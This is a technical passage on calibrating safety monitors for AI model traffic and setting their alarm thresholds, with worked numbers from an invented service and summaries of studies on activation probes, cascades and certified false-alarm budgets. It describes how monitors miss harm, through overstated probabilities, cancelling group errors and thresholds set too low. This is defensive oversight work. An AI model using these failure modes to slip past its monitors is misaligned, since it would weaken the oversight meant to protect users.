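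ECE has the same problem, because it weights every error by its share of traffic. Suppose the map reports 30% for 300 of the day's exchanges when only 10% of them are harmful, and is exactly right about the rest. Reviewers would expect 90 harmful exchanges in this group and find 30. The error adds (300/1,000,000) × 0.20 = 0.00006 to the ECE. A monitor that reported 0% for everything would have an ECE of 0.0001, which would look excellent beside the forecasting probe's 0.044. The scoring rules are more sensitive to the threefold error. The error adds 0.000012 to the Brier score, or 12% of the constant report's score.

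A second weakness of ECE is that it uses absolute differences. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of reporting 49% for an event with a frequency of 50%, a gap of 0.01, and reporting 0.01% for an event with a frequency of 1%, a gap of 0.0099. ECE treats these as about equally bad, though the second report is wrong by a factor of 100. The paper's alternative, test-based calibration error, applies a statistical test to each prediction and reports the percentage that differ significantly from the observed frequency in their bin. This puts rare and common events on the same scale. But by default it still weights the bins by traffic, so the 300 overstated alarms would add only 0.03 on its scale of 0 to 100. To notice them, the operator would have to read the test results bin by bin.

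### A diagram for rare harm

Log-odds axes make the important part of the diagram visible by spreading out small probabilities. The distance between 30% (−0.85) and 10% (−2.20) is the same as the distance between 0.03% and roughly 0.008%. On these axes, an over-confident probe also gives a straight line with a slope below 1, and a base-rate error gives a line parallel to the diagonal, 9.21 units below it in the invented service.

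The bins need to change too. Equal-count bins are a common remedy, but ten of them would put nearly all the harm in the top bin, as in histogram binning. Bins that each cover a factor of ten in probability work better:

| Reported probability | Exchanges a day | Harmful | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | 963,100 | 4 | 0.0004% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 29,300 | 9 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 6,490 | 18 | 0.28% |
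| 1% to 10% | 980 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Above 10% | 130 | 43 | 33% |

The last three rows contain only 7,600 exchanges, 87 of them harmful, so the operator could label every one of them each day and sample the rest. The operator has to use the sampling weights to calculate the observed share in sampled rows. Each point on the diagram should be labeled with its number of harmful cases, which determines how precise the point is. A bin with no harmful cases has no finite log-odds, so the operator should plot an upper limit instead, such as 3/n from the rule of three.

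### Telling miscalibration from chance

Even a perfectly calibrated monitor produces points off the diagonal. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced consistency bars, which show how far off the points can be by chance. To compute them, the operator assumes that the reported probabilities are correct, randomly labels each exchange as harmful or harmless according to its reported probability, and recalculates the share of harmful exchanges in each bin. The operator repeats this 1,000 times, and the bar for each bin spans the middle 95% of its simulated shares.

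For the 300 exchanges with a reported probability of 30%, the bar runs from about 74 to 106 harmful cases. The observed count of 30 is far outside it, so the diagram clearly shows an error that hardly changes the ECE. For 20 exchanges with a reported probability of 10%, the bar would run from 0 to 5 harmful cases, so finding 4 would be weak evidence of a problem. With ten bins and 95% bars, even a perfectly calibrated monitor has about a 40% chance of at least one point outside its bar.

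The choice of bins can also change a reliability diagram substantially. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the same 92 days of rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got drastically different diagrams. Equal-count bins were also unstable, typically because several identical forecasts fell at the boundary between two bins.

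CORP, a method from Dimitriadis and colleagues, draws the reliability curve with isotonic regression, which sets the bins from the data, so two analysts with the same data get the same diagram. In their simulations, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than fixed or equal-count bins at every sample size. The diagram can include consistency bands around the diagonal, which show how far the curve could stray by chance if the monitor were calibrated, or confidence bands around the curve, which show where the true curve probably lies.

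CORP has limits for a safety monitor. Isotonic regression produces zeros at low scores, which cannot be plotted on log-odds axes. CORP also hides any real dip in the curve, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that isotonic regression is a poor fit when the true curve is not monotonic. The curve could dip if the highest scores come from harmless security training material that the probe mistakes for attack code. All these bars and bands also assume that cases are independent, so they are too narrow if one customer sends 20 of the day's harmful exchanges.

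### Testing the range where decisions are made

An operator that sends exchanges to reviewers at 1% needs accurate probabilities around 1%, and it matters much less whether 0.0004% should have been 0.0002%. It should therefore test the decision range separately. To measure a frequency of about 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the operator needs

n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500

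labelled cases, of which about 15 will be harmful. With the map above, the invented service gives about 1,450 exchanges a day a probability between 0.5% and 2%, so labelling one day's worth is nearly enough. At 0.1%, the same relative precision takes about 15,000 cases, again with about 15 harmful ones.

The simplest test is to add up the reported probabilities in the range and compare the total with the number of harmful exchanges. Afrin and Shihab prove that the true calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the average reported probability and the rate of harmful exchanges, so a large gap is enough to reject the map. A wrong map can still produce a small gap, because probabilities that are too high in one part of the range can cancel out those that are too low in another.

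Gao distinguishes between having enough calibration cases in the tail to certify a threshold and having calibration cases with the same distribution as live ones. Labelling more cases from an old or artificial source helps only with the number of cases, not with any mismatch in distribution.

### Binned ECE is biased

A published ECE also includes measurement error. The formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. A bin of 50 cases with a true frequency of 50% will be off by 5.6 points on average, even if the reported probability is exactly right. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 test cases and 15 equal-width bins, and the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. They found that this bias is worst for perfectly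 calibrated models. With very large samples, the measured ECE can instead be too low, because opposite errors within a bin cancel.

In a small probe study, even a perfectly calibrated monitor can have an ECE well above zero by chance. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a ten-bin ECE of 0.093 for a monitor that reads a model's hidden states, tested on 135 families of items. If each family counts as one case, a perfectly calibrated monitor with outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.085 by chance, so the reported figure is little evidence of miscalibration.

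The bias also affects comparisons between monitors, because its size can differ between models, according to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019). For ten image models, Roelofs and colleagues checked which of three recalibration methods came out best under each measure. The standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for only three models. Their own version, which uses as many equal-count bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise from bin to bin, did so for seven. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends a debiased ECE, which subtracts an estimate of the chance component, for statistical tests because tests with the ordinary ECE reject well-calibrated models too often. The number of bins mattered less than these problems in at least one test. On artificial data with an ECE of about 0.43,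 *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that going from 5 to 50 bins changed the standard ECE by at most 0.02.

An operator can avoid most of the trouble by reusing the simulated labels from the consistency bars. Computing the ECE for each simulated set gives the range to expect from a calibrated monitor, and only a measured ECE above that range indicates miscalibration.

### Errors that cancel between groups

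A monitor can be calibrated over all traffic but badly wrong for every group of users within it. In the invented service, the pooled map assigns a probability of 0.4% to a score of 4.6, but the correct probability is 17% for new accounts and 0.2% for the rest. Of 1,000 exchanges with that score, about 12 come from new accounts, and two of those are harmful, as are two of the other 988. The overall rate is therefore 4 in 1,000, which matches the map's 0.4%, so a pooled reliability diagram can't reveal the error, however many labels it uses.

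The same can happen across languages, products or subjects. The forecasting probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* had an ECE of 0.044 on its main test set, 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. Errors on unusual inputs can also cancel errors on typical ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes a measure that prevents this by binning cases by both confidence and closeness to other cases. It uses 150 bins, which leaves few cases in each.

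Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks for calibration in many groups at once. The developer lists the groups, which may overlap, and chooses a tolerance α. For every group G and every reported probability v, the monitor must satisfy

|P(harm | G, report = v) − v| ≤ α

One way to achieve this is to find a group and a reported probability where the gap exceeds α, shift those reports by the gap, and repeat until no such gap remains. Each shift lowers the squared error, so the process eventually stops.

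When harm is rare, an absolute tolerance α can miss large relative errors. If α is one percentage point, a monitor that always reports 0.01% for new accounts in the invented service would pass, even though their true rate is 0.5%. A limit on the ratio of the two probabilities, or on the difference in their log-odds, would catch the error. The check also needs many labeled harmful cases. Ten groups with four probability bands each make 40 cells, so 15 harmful cases per cell add up to 600, as many as the whole service produces in six days. An operator with fewer can start by comparing the total reported probability in each group with the number of harmful exchanges. This takes one comparison per group and would expose the problem with new accounts.

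### High-stakes probes that reported too little

McKenzie and colleagues provide one of the few published sets of reliability diagrams for safety probes. They drew calibration curves for their three best probe designs on six outside datasets, using GPT-4o's labels as ground truth. Most of the curves were above the diagonal, so conversations were high-stakes more often than the probes predicted. Calibration was especially poor on two datasets. One, a set of medical dialogues, had only 86 test examples, and they attribute its erratic curve to the small number in each bin. The other contained messages about mental health, which the probes also ranked badly. This suggests that the probes had not learned to recognize high stakes in those messages, and a new mapping from scores to probabilities would not fix that.

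Some of the gap may come from the labels. If GPT-4o labels borderline conversations high-stakes more often than people do, the probabilities from a well-calibrated probe would look too low. The labels agreed with human judgements 86.7% of the time, more than the human annotators agreed with each other (77.6%), but the other 13% could still shift the reliability curve.

The direction of the error also holds only for the test sets, which were half high-stakes. Suppose a probe reports a 30% probability for a group of conversations in such a set, and 50% of them are high-stakes. In live traffic where only 1% of conversations are high-stakes, the true probability for the same score would be 1%, so the probe would overstate the risk thirtyfold.

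In a blog post about the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues write that poor calibration is not necessarily a problem for filtering, but that decisions affecting users would require a correction. That is right for a filter like theirs, which passes a fixed share of conversations to a stronger model according to their rank, because recalibrating the scores with an increasing function doesn't change the ranks. Calibration does matter if the filter instead passes on everything above a stated probability. If the operator of the invented service wants at least a quarter of its alarms to be real, and therefore sends reviewers the 300 exchanges with overstated probabilities, only a tenth of those alarms will be real.

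## Choosing the alarm threshold

An operator can set a monitor's alarm threshold from how harmful misses and false alarms are, from a limit on false alarms, or from the number of exchanges its reviewers can read. The table applies each rule to the invented service, using the same invented bell curves as before (average scores of 8 and −8, and a fitted slope of 0.8).

| Rule | Score cut-off | Alarms a day | Harmful exchanges caught | Probability of harm at the cut-off |
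|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 200 times as much as a false alarm | 4.9 | 2,050 | 76 | 0.5% |
| At most 0.05% of harmless exchanges flagged | 6.7 | 560 | 61 | 2.1% |
| Reviewers can read 300 exchanges a day | 7.6 | 300 | 54 | 4.2% |

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose an exchange is harmful with probability p. If a false alarm costs C_FP, flagging the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. If a miss costs C_FN, letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

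p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is a 1/201 probability of harm, or about 0.5%, which is a log-odds of −5.3. The invented service's prior correction subtracts 9.21 from the log-odds. Adding that back gives the threshold on the scale where half of exchanges are harmful, which is a log-odds of 3.9, or a probability of 98%. Dividing 3.9 by the slope of 0.8 gives a raw score of 4.9. An operator who skipped both corrections and flagged every exchange with a sigmoid output above 0.5% would get about 273,000 false alarms a day.

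The loss assigned to a miss should include only the harm that an alarm would have prevented. If half the alarms reach a reviewer too late to change anything, that loss halves and the threshold rises to 1%.

These costs are hard to estimate, but rough figures are good enough. If the true cost ratio is 200 and the operator uses 100 or 400, the total cost of errors rises by only 5% or 7%, respectively. A base rate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the threshold and raises the total cost by the same amounts.

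The cost rule can also use error rates. Lowering the threshold slightly increases both the TPR and the FPR. As mkffl derives in *Decisions Part 2* (2021), the cheapest threshold is the one where the increase in TPR divided by the increase in FPR equals

(harmless share × C_FP) / (harmful share × C_FN)

In the invented service this is 9,999/200, or about 50. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm if an exchange's score is at least 50 times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones. The natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9, which is the same cut-off as before.

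### The weights in Google DeepMind's Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about past security breaches. They chose these weights partly because they wanted almost never to flag ordinary prompts but could accept occasional flags on hard negatives. Their other reason was that "true negatives are very rare", by which they presumably meant that attacks are rare.

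The threshold was set using data that contained only ordinary prompts and attacks, so the weight of 2 affected only the comparison of finished probes, not the threshold. The threshold depended on the ratio of 50 to 5, which makes a prompt worth flagging if its score is at least ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts.

These weights apply to rates, and one percentage point of FPR covers far more prompts than one percentage point of missed attacks, so the heavier weight on FPR doesn't necessarily mean that a false alarm is worse than a miss. Under the cost rule, a ratio of ten is right whenever the odds of an attack multiplied by the relative cost of a miss equal 0.1. If a miss costs the same as a false alarm, the implied base rate is 1 in 11. If it costs 200 times as much, the base rate is about 1 in 2,000, and if it costs 1,000 times as much, about 1 in 10,000. We cannot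 tell from the weights alone which of these applies.

The invented service should therefore check how much worse a miss is than a false alarm in its own case before copying the weights. With a ratio of ten, it would flag exchanges with a probability of harm as low as 0.1% and produce about 7,500 false alarms a day. That makes sense only if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. With the higher weight, the probe they selected for further tests missed 8.6% of short attacks instead of 16.7%, while its false positive rate on short ordinary prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. It also flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives, so legitimate security questions would trigger false alarms nearly ten times as often as ordinary prompts.

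### False-alarm budgets and reviewer capacity

With a false-alarm budget, the operator sets the highest acceptable FPR and catches as much harm as possible without exceeding it. Gao uses this rule because the costs of reviewing and blocking were unknown. The operator can choose the budget by working out how often users would notice false alarms. If an alarm blocks the reply, someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would be wrongly blocked about once every five days at an FPR of 1%, and once every 100 days at 0.05%.

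A hard limit on FPR can make probes awkward to compare, because a tiny change in FPR can decide whether a probe passes. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used hard limits but found the sudden jumps confusing.

Under the capacity rule, reviewers read a fixed number of the highest-scoring exchanges. This keeps the workload steady, but the number of alarms doesn't change with the number of harmful exchanges. If an attack campaign produced 1,000 harmful exchanges in one day, reviewers with time for 300 would leave at least 700 unread. A live monitor also can't identify the day's top 300 exchanges until the day is over, so the operator has to use a cut-off that produced about 300 alarms a day in recent traffic.

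In the invented service, an exchange just below the capacity cut-off has a 4.2% probability of harm. If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, reading that exchange prevents an expected loss equal to about eight false alarms and adds about one. Adding reviewers would be worthwhile until the team was reading about 2,050 exchanges a day. The operator needs calibrated probabilities to work this out, but can find the 300 highest scores without them.

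### Does the operator need a probability?

There is a good case for setting the threshold on harmless traffic and never computing a probability. An increasing map from scores to probabilities can't improve detection at a given false-positive rate. Fitting the map also requires harmful examples, while the threshold needs only harmless ones, which are plentiful. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) describes detectors trained on safe text alone, using features from sparse autoencoders. One of them had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.94 on six models, against 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on labelled examples. An operator with no harmful examples couldn't fit a map from such a detector's scores to probabilities, but could still use a false-alarm budget to set the threshold.

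Trusting a score because it looks like a probability can also go badly wrong. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested small models that score yes-or-no questions between 0 and 1, alongside more conventional classifiers, on moderation, agent safety and document filtering. They wanted to limit the share of harmful cases among those the system let through, or of relevant documents among those it discarded. They prove that if the scores are exactly calibrated, letting through or discarding only cases that score below 10% keeps this share below 10%. They also prove that the share can exceed the limit if scores in that range are too low.

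The table compares three ways of setting the threshold across 282 combinations of model, dataset and limit. The percentages in the second column leave out combinations in which the rule gave no threshold or let nothing through on the test set.

| Rule | Exceeded the limit on test data | Average excess (percentage points) | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the score as a probability | 42.0% | 7.1 | 32 |
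| Choose the threshold that just meets the limit on calibration data | 51.7% | 1.2 | 73 |
| Learn-then-Test, which adds a statistical margin | 7.8% | 0.1 | 129 |

With the margin, thresholds met their limits much more reliably, but in nearly half the combinations the method could not certify any threshold. The middle rule exceeded its limit about half the time because a threshold that just meets a limit on one sample is about as likely to exceed it as to meet it on another. Messoudi and Mansar tested the models' scores as supplied, without fitting a new map to them, so the results are evidence against using uncalibrated scores but don't show that calibrated ones would fail. Their limits of 5% to 50% would also be meaningless for the invented service, where the harmful share is only 0.01% even if everything is let through.

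One reason to use a probability is that a false-alarm budget limits only false alarms. A monitor can meet its budget and still miss most of the harm, and the budget doesn't show how many alarms are real. Another reason is that the same probability can support several decisions. In the invented service, a 3% probability of harm justifies a review but is far too low to justify closing an account.

Probabilities also help when base rates differ. In the invented service, an alarm threshold of 0.5% probability of harm corresponds to a raw score of about 0 for new accounts, whose base rate is 0.5%, and 5.7 for other accounts. A single raw-score threshold between these values would be too high for new accounts and too low for the rest.

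The operator can combine the two approaches by calculating a probability from the score and the account's age, ranking exchanges by that probability, and setting the cut-off on harmless traffic. With the same 500 false alarms a day, this would catch about 75 harmful exchanges instead of 61. It would also give harmless new users an FPR of 1.7%, about 50 times the rate for everyone else, so the operator might want a separate limit for new users.

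### Certifying a threshold from harmless scores

An FPR measured on a sample can be lower than the true FPR by chance. Gao accounts for this with a method based on the ranking of harmless scores. An operator with m independent harmless exchanges could set the threshold at the highest of their scores and flag only exchanges that score strictly higher.

Let α be the budget, and let q be the score that exactly a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. The true FPR is over budget only if the threshold is below q, which requires all m sample scores to be below q. Each one is below q with probability 1 − α, so the chance that they all are is (1 − α)^m. To keep this chance at or below 5%, the operator needs

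m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

| False-alarm budget | Harmless units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

Each number is about 3/α, which is the rule of three again. With fewer units, no observed score is high enough to certify, so Gao's method sets no threshold.

The minimum sample gives a very strict threshold. With 5,990 harmless exchanges, the true FPR averages 1/5,991, or 0.017%, a third of the 0.05% budget. A larger sample allows the operator to use a lower-ranked score. The r-th highest score exceeds the budget only if fewer than r of the m scores are above q, and the operator can calculate that probability from the binomial distribution. It then uses the largest r for which the probability is at most 5%. For the invented service and its 0.05% budget, this gives:

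| Harmless exchanges | Rank used as the threshold | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,990 | 1st | 0.017% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2nd | 0.020% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 39th | 0.039% | 59% |
| Unlimited | – | 0.050% | 61% |

The operator needs to label only about 50 exchanges in a sample of 100,000. It can score a random sample of live traffic, then label exchanges from the highest score down until it has found 39 harmless ones. This takes about 50 labels because the sample would contain only about ten harmful exchanges. Without labels, a few high-scoring attacks in the sample could push the threshold above many of the attacks the monitor should catch.

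The units must be independent, so 5,990 exchanges from 600 conversations are not enough. If the budget applies to whole conversations, the operator should treat each harmless conversation as one unit and use its highest score, which also accounts for repeated chances of a false alarm. The certificate applies to harmless traffic as a whole, so a single customer group can have a much higher FPR. It also applies to only one threshold, so an operator that certifies a new threshold every week should expect up to two or three a year to exceed the budget.

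Tied scores can also cause problems when setting a threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tested monitors that predict failures by AI agents, used a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms. Its first version compared scores at too low a numerical precision, so tied scores counted as alarms and inflated both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate in several runs. After the correction, 25 of the 48 runs raised no alarms on the test data. The monitors had a limited number of risk levels, and successful agent runs reached the highest level so often that raising alarms there would have exceeded the 10% limit. A probe whose stored outputs round to exactly 1 would have the same problem.

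### Why extrapolating the tail is risky

Gao sets the threshold using only scores that appear in the sample of harmless exchanges. An operator with only 500 such exchanges could instead fit a bell curve to their scores and calculate where the top 0.05% begins, but the curve would depend mostly on typical exchanges, while false alarms come from unusual ones.

Suppose that one in 1,000 harmless exchanges in the invented service is security training material, which scores like attack code. These exchanges hardly change the mean or the spread, so a bell curve fitted to all harmless traffic would put the threshold for a 0.05% FPR at a score of about 6.8. But 60% of the training material scores above that, which raises the true FPR to 0.11%, about twice the budget. A sample of 500 harmless exchanges has a 61% chance of containing no training material, so the curve could fit the whole sample well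 and still set the threshold too low. A sample of 5,990 would contain about six such exchanges, and their high scores would raise a certified threshold.

### Guarantees from other methods

Conformal risk control, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), gives a weaker guarantee with less data. For false alarms, the operator chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

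where n is the number of harmless calibration units and k is the number of them that the threshold flags. The guarantee is that the FPR is within the budget on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* specifies that this average is over both the calibration data and the new case.

With 100 harmless units and a 5% budget, the rule allows four flagged units, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. The expected FPR is 5/101, just under 5%, but the true FPR exceeds 5% for 44% of possible calibration sets. Gao's method would use the second-highest score, which reduces that share to 3.7%. An operator that sets one threshold and uses it for months will probably care more about that threshold's FPR than about the average across possible calibration sets.

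Conformal risk control, however, has weaker assumptions than Gao's guarantee, which requires independent cases. According to *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), the calibration cases and the new case need only be exchangeable, with the trained model held fixed.

The method also requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. The number of false alarms meets this condition because raising the threshold can only remove them. The share of alarms that are false does not, since a higher threshold may remove a real alarm and leave a false one. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that the condition ensures the threshold chosen without the new case is at least as cautious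 as the one the operator would choose with that case included.

This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to promise a certain precision. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar target, the error rate among the answers a language model chooses to give. The paper constructs an exact counterexample in which an existing method exceeds its error limit. That method picks the most permissive threshold that looks safe on the calibration data. The paper's own method starts from a threshold already certified as safe and searches only a short distance beyond it.

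*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) can handle such targets. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and it keeps only the thresholds for which the calibration data reject that hypothesis. With 95% confidence, every threshold it keeps is within the limit. For example, if an operator labels 200 exchanges flagged at one threshold, at least 61 must be harmful to certify that at least a quarter of the alarms at that threshold are real.

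Testing many thresholds increases the risk of certifying a bad one by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of this error among the candidates, so 100 candidates need at least 149 harmless units for a 5% false-alarm budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually get better results by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, here from the strictest down, and stopping at the first failure. This needs no correction if the operator chooses the order without looking at the calibration data. For an FPR budget and a fine grid of candidates, fixed-order testing gives nearly the same threshold as ranking the harmless scores.

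| Method | Guarantee | What varies by chance | Minimum harmless units for a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked harmless scores | The true FPR is within budget, with 95% confidence | The calibration set | 59 |
| Conformal risk control | The FPR is within budget on average | The calibration set and the new case | 19 |
| Learn-then-Test, fixed order | Every certified threshold is within budget, with 95% confidence | The calibration set | 59 |

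All these guarantees assume that live traffic resembles the calibration set.

### A simple threshold for replies in progress

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues applied these ideas to output that a model is still producing. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score crosses a fixed threshold. They count an alarm at any step of a safe output as a false alarm, so the budget already covers the repeated chances of one within an output. They set the threshold either by conformal risk control or by a stricter method that keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget with high probability.

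This monitor was compared with e-valuators, which train a separate classifier for each step and combine the results into a running statistical test. The test data were solutions to mathematics problems and harmful conversations, and the scores came from separate models instead of activation probes. The monitor's simple thresholds kept false alarms within the budget in all the tests, but one type of e-valuator exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on one model's mathematics solutions.

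Neither approach was consistently better at detection. An e-valuator caught the most unsafe outputs on one set of harmful conversations, and the simple thresholds caught the most on the other. The simple thresholds raised their correct alarms earlier, about halfway through the incorrect mathematics solutions, which matters if an alarm is meant to stop the output. But Schirmer and colleagues tested budgets of 5% and above, at least 100 times the invented service's 0.05%, so it is unclear whether the comparison would hold at that budget.

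The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies when the scores came from a model trained to detect harm token by token, but fewer than 80% on the other set of conversations, where the scores came from a general safety model. On one model's mathematics solutions, replacing the external scores with the model's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation, cut the detection rate from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm budget of 30%.

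The same methods can limit misses instead of false alarms if the operator sets the threshold using harmful cases. Certifying a miss rate of at most 10% takes at least 29 independent harmful units, by the formula above. The operator then has to accept whatever FPR that threshold produces.

### Gao's tests of certified thresholds

Gao tested how well monitors with high AUROCs detect harm at certified thresholds. One test used McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. In the other two, monitors predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request and whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task. The table gives the results for monitors that combined activations with visible text. Before looking at results at these thresholds, Gao had required a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets.

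| Test | AUROC | Harmless calibration units | TPR (and FPR) at the 5% budget | TPR (and FPR) at the 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 69 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 372 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Web agent | 0.871 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

None of the monitors met the requirement, but the activations were useful. At the 5% budget, text-only monitors had true positive rates of 38% on high-stakes inputs and 61% on refusals.

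The reasons for falling short differ. For high-stakes inputs, there were only 69 harmless units, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest harmless score. This kept the FPR far below the budget, so a larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. For refusals, more data would have helped less at the 5% budget. Even when Gao set that threshold without a safety margin, the activation monitor's TPR was only 75%, because too many refused requests scored no higher than the top few per cent of requests that were not refused. At the 10% budget, dropping the margin raised the activation monitor's TPR from 78% to 81%, but also raised its FPR to 11.4%, over the budget.

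The web agent had only 23 harmless units, but a 10% budget requires at least 29 and a 5% budget at least 59. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, so its measured FPR is 0%. Gao reports this as a failure to set a threshold, because a table showing only the FPR would make it look perfect. Even with enough units, certified thresholds exceeded their budget on new cases in Gao's AgentDojo test.

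Gao's retrained refusal probe had a lower AUROC but caught more at the 10% budget, and it also reduced the FPR there from 8.7% to 6.7%. An operator choosing between the two probes by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that budget. Ordinary AUROC covers every FPR, including rates no operator would accept, so Gao's retraining optimized the area under the curve only for FPRs from 0 to 10%. The method is not dependable, because Gao tried it after seeing the test results, and the version aimed at the 5% budget cut the TPR from 72% to 57%.

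## Using the probabilities in a monitor with several stages

A single threshold separates exchanges that raise an alarm from those that don't, but an operator can usually respond in more than two ways. The operator can log an exchange, send it to a second model, send it to a person or block the reply. Each response makes sense over a different range of probabilities.

### When a stronger response is worth its price

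Suppose a harmful exchange that nobody stops causes a loss L, and a response that costs c prevents a share r of that loss. If the exchange is harmful with probability p, the response is worth making when

p × r × L > c

Suppose the loss for the invented service is $1,000 and a human review costs $5, which keeps the earlier ratio of 200 to 1, and that a reviewer who finds harm can prevent the whole loss. A review is then worth its cost whenever the probability of harm is above 0.5%.

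A second model is much cheaper to run, but its price includes the unnecessary reviews it causes. Suppose it costs $0.01 per exchange, flags 80% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones, and passes whatever it flags to a reviewer. Calling it pays when

p × 0.80 × ($1,000 − $5) > $0.01 + (1 − p) × 0.01 × $5

which is true for any p above about 0.0075%. The computation costs one cent and the false alarms cost about five, so the operator would save more by halving the model's false positive rate than by finding a model that runs for free.

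Above 2.4%, the operator should send the exchange straight to a person, because the second model clears a fifth of the harmful exchanges it reads, and the expected loss from those misses is larger than the review time it saves. If wrongly blocking a customer costs $50 and a review costs $5, blocking without a review is cheaper only when (1 − p) × $50 is less than $5, so p has to exceed 90%. That threshold depends heavily on how fast the reviewers are. If a tenth of the loss has already happened by the time they act, the threshold falls to 30%.

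With the bell curves from earlier sections, these invented costs divide the day's traffic as follows:

| Probability of harm | Response | Exchanges a day | Harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0075% | Log | 956,300 | 3 |
| 0.0075% to 2.4% | Second model | 43,200 | 37 |
| 2.4% to 90% | Person | 490 | 52 |
| Above 90% | Block | 8 | 8 |

The second model passes about 30 of its 37 harmful exchanges to reviewers, along with about 430 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore read about 950 exchanges a day, and the monitor stops about 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Without the second model, sending everything above 0.5% to reviewers would take 2,050 reviews and catch 76. The comparison is somewhat optimistic because it assumes the second model's error rates are the same at every probe score.

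A monitor can also respond in ways that fall between logging a request and blocking it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of one. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. If a weaker answer cost a customer with a harmless request $1, and the weaker model could not help cause the harm at all, switching models would be worthwhile once the probability of harm reached about 0.1%. Anthropic also describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin means blocking at a lower probability of harm.

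### Cascades with two thresholds

A cascade is a monitor whose first stage uses little compute and passes some cases to a second stage that uses more. Kramár and colleagues built one with two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade classifies a prompt as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. If the score is between the two, the cascade uses a language model's classification.

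The simplest way to choose the two thresholds is to set them at equal distances above and below the cut-off that the probe would use alone. Equal margins don't suit the invented service, where that cut-off is a score of 4.9 and the range worth sending to the second model runs from −0.35 to 6.9, extending 5.2 units below the cut-off and 2.0 above it. Kramár and colleagues also considered equal margins, but got their main results by choosing the two thresholds separately on validation data.

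The weighted error described in the previous section was 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade that deferred about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either alone. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings tested, so the evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash alone is weak. The evidence that it costs less is stronger, because Flash reads only a small share of the prompts.

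Sending more cases to Flash eventually raised the error, likely because Flash and the probe are more accurate on different kinds of input. Flash missed 14% of multi-turn attacks and the probe 26%, but Flash flagged 14% of short harmless security questions and the probe only 7%. Using Flash's result for every case therefore also replaces the probe's result where the probe is more reliable. Cascades with Flash as the second stage also beat those with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the comparison treated Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

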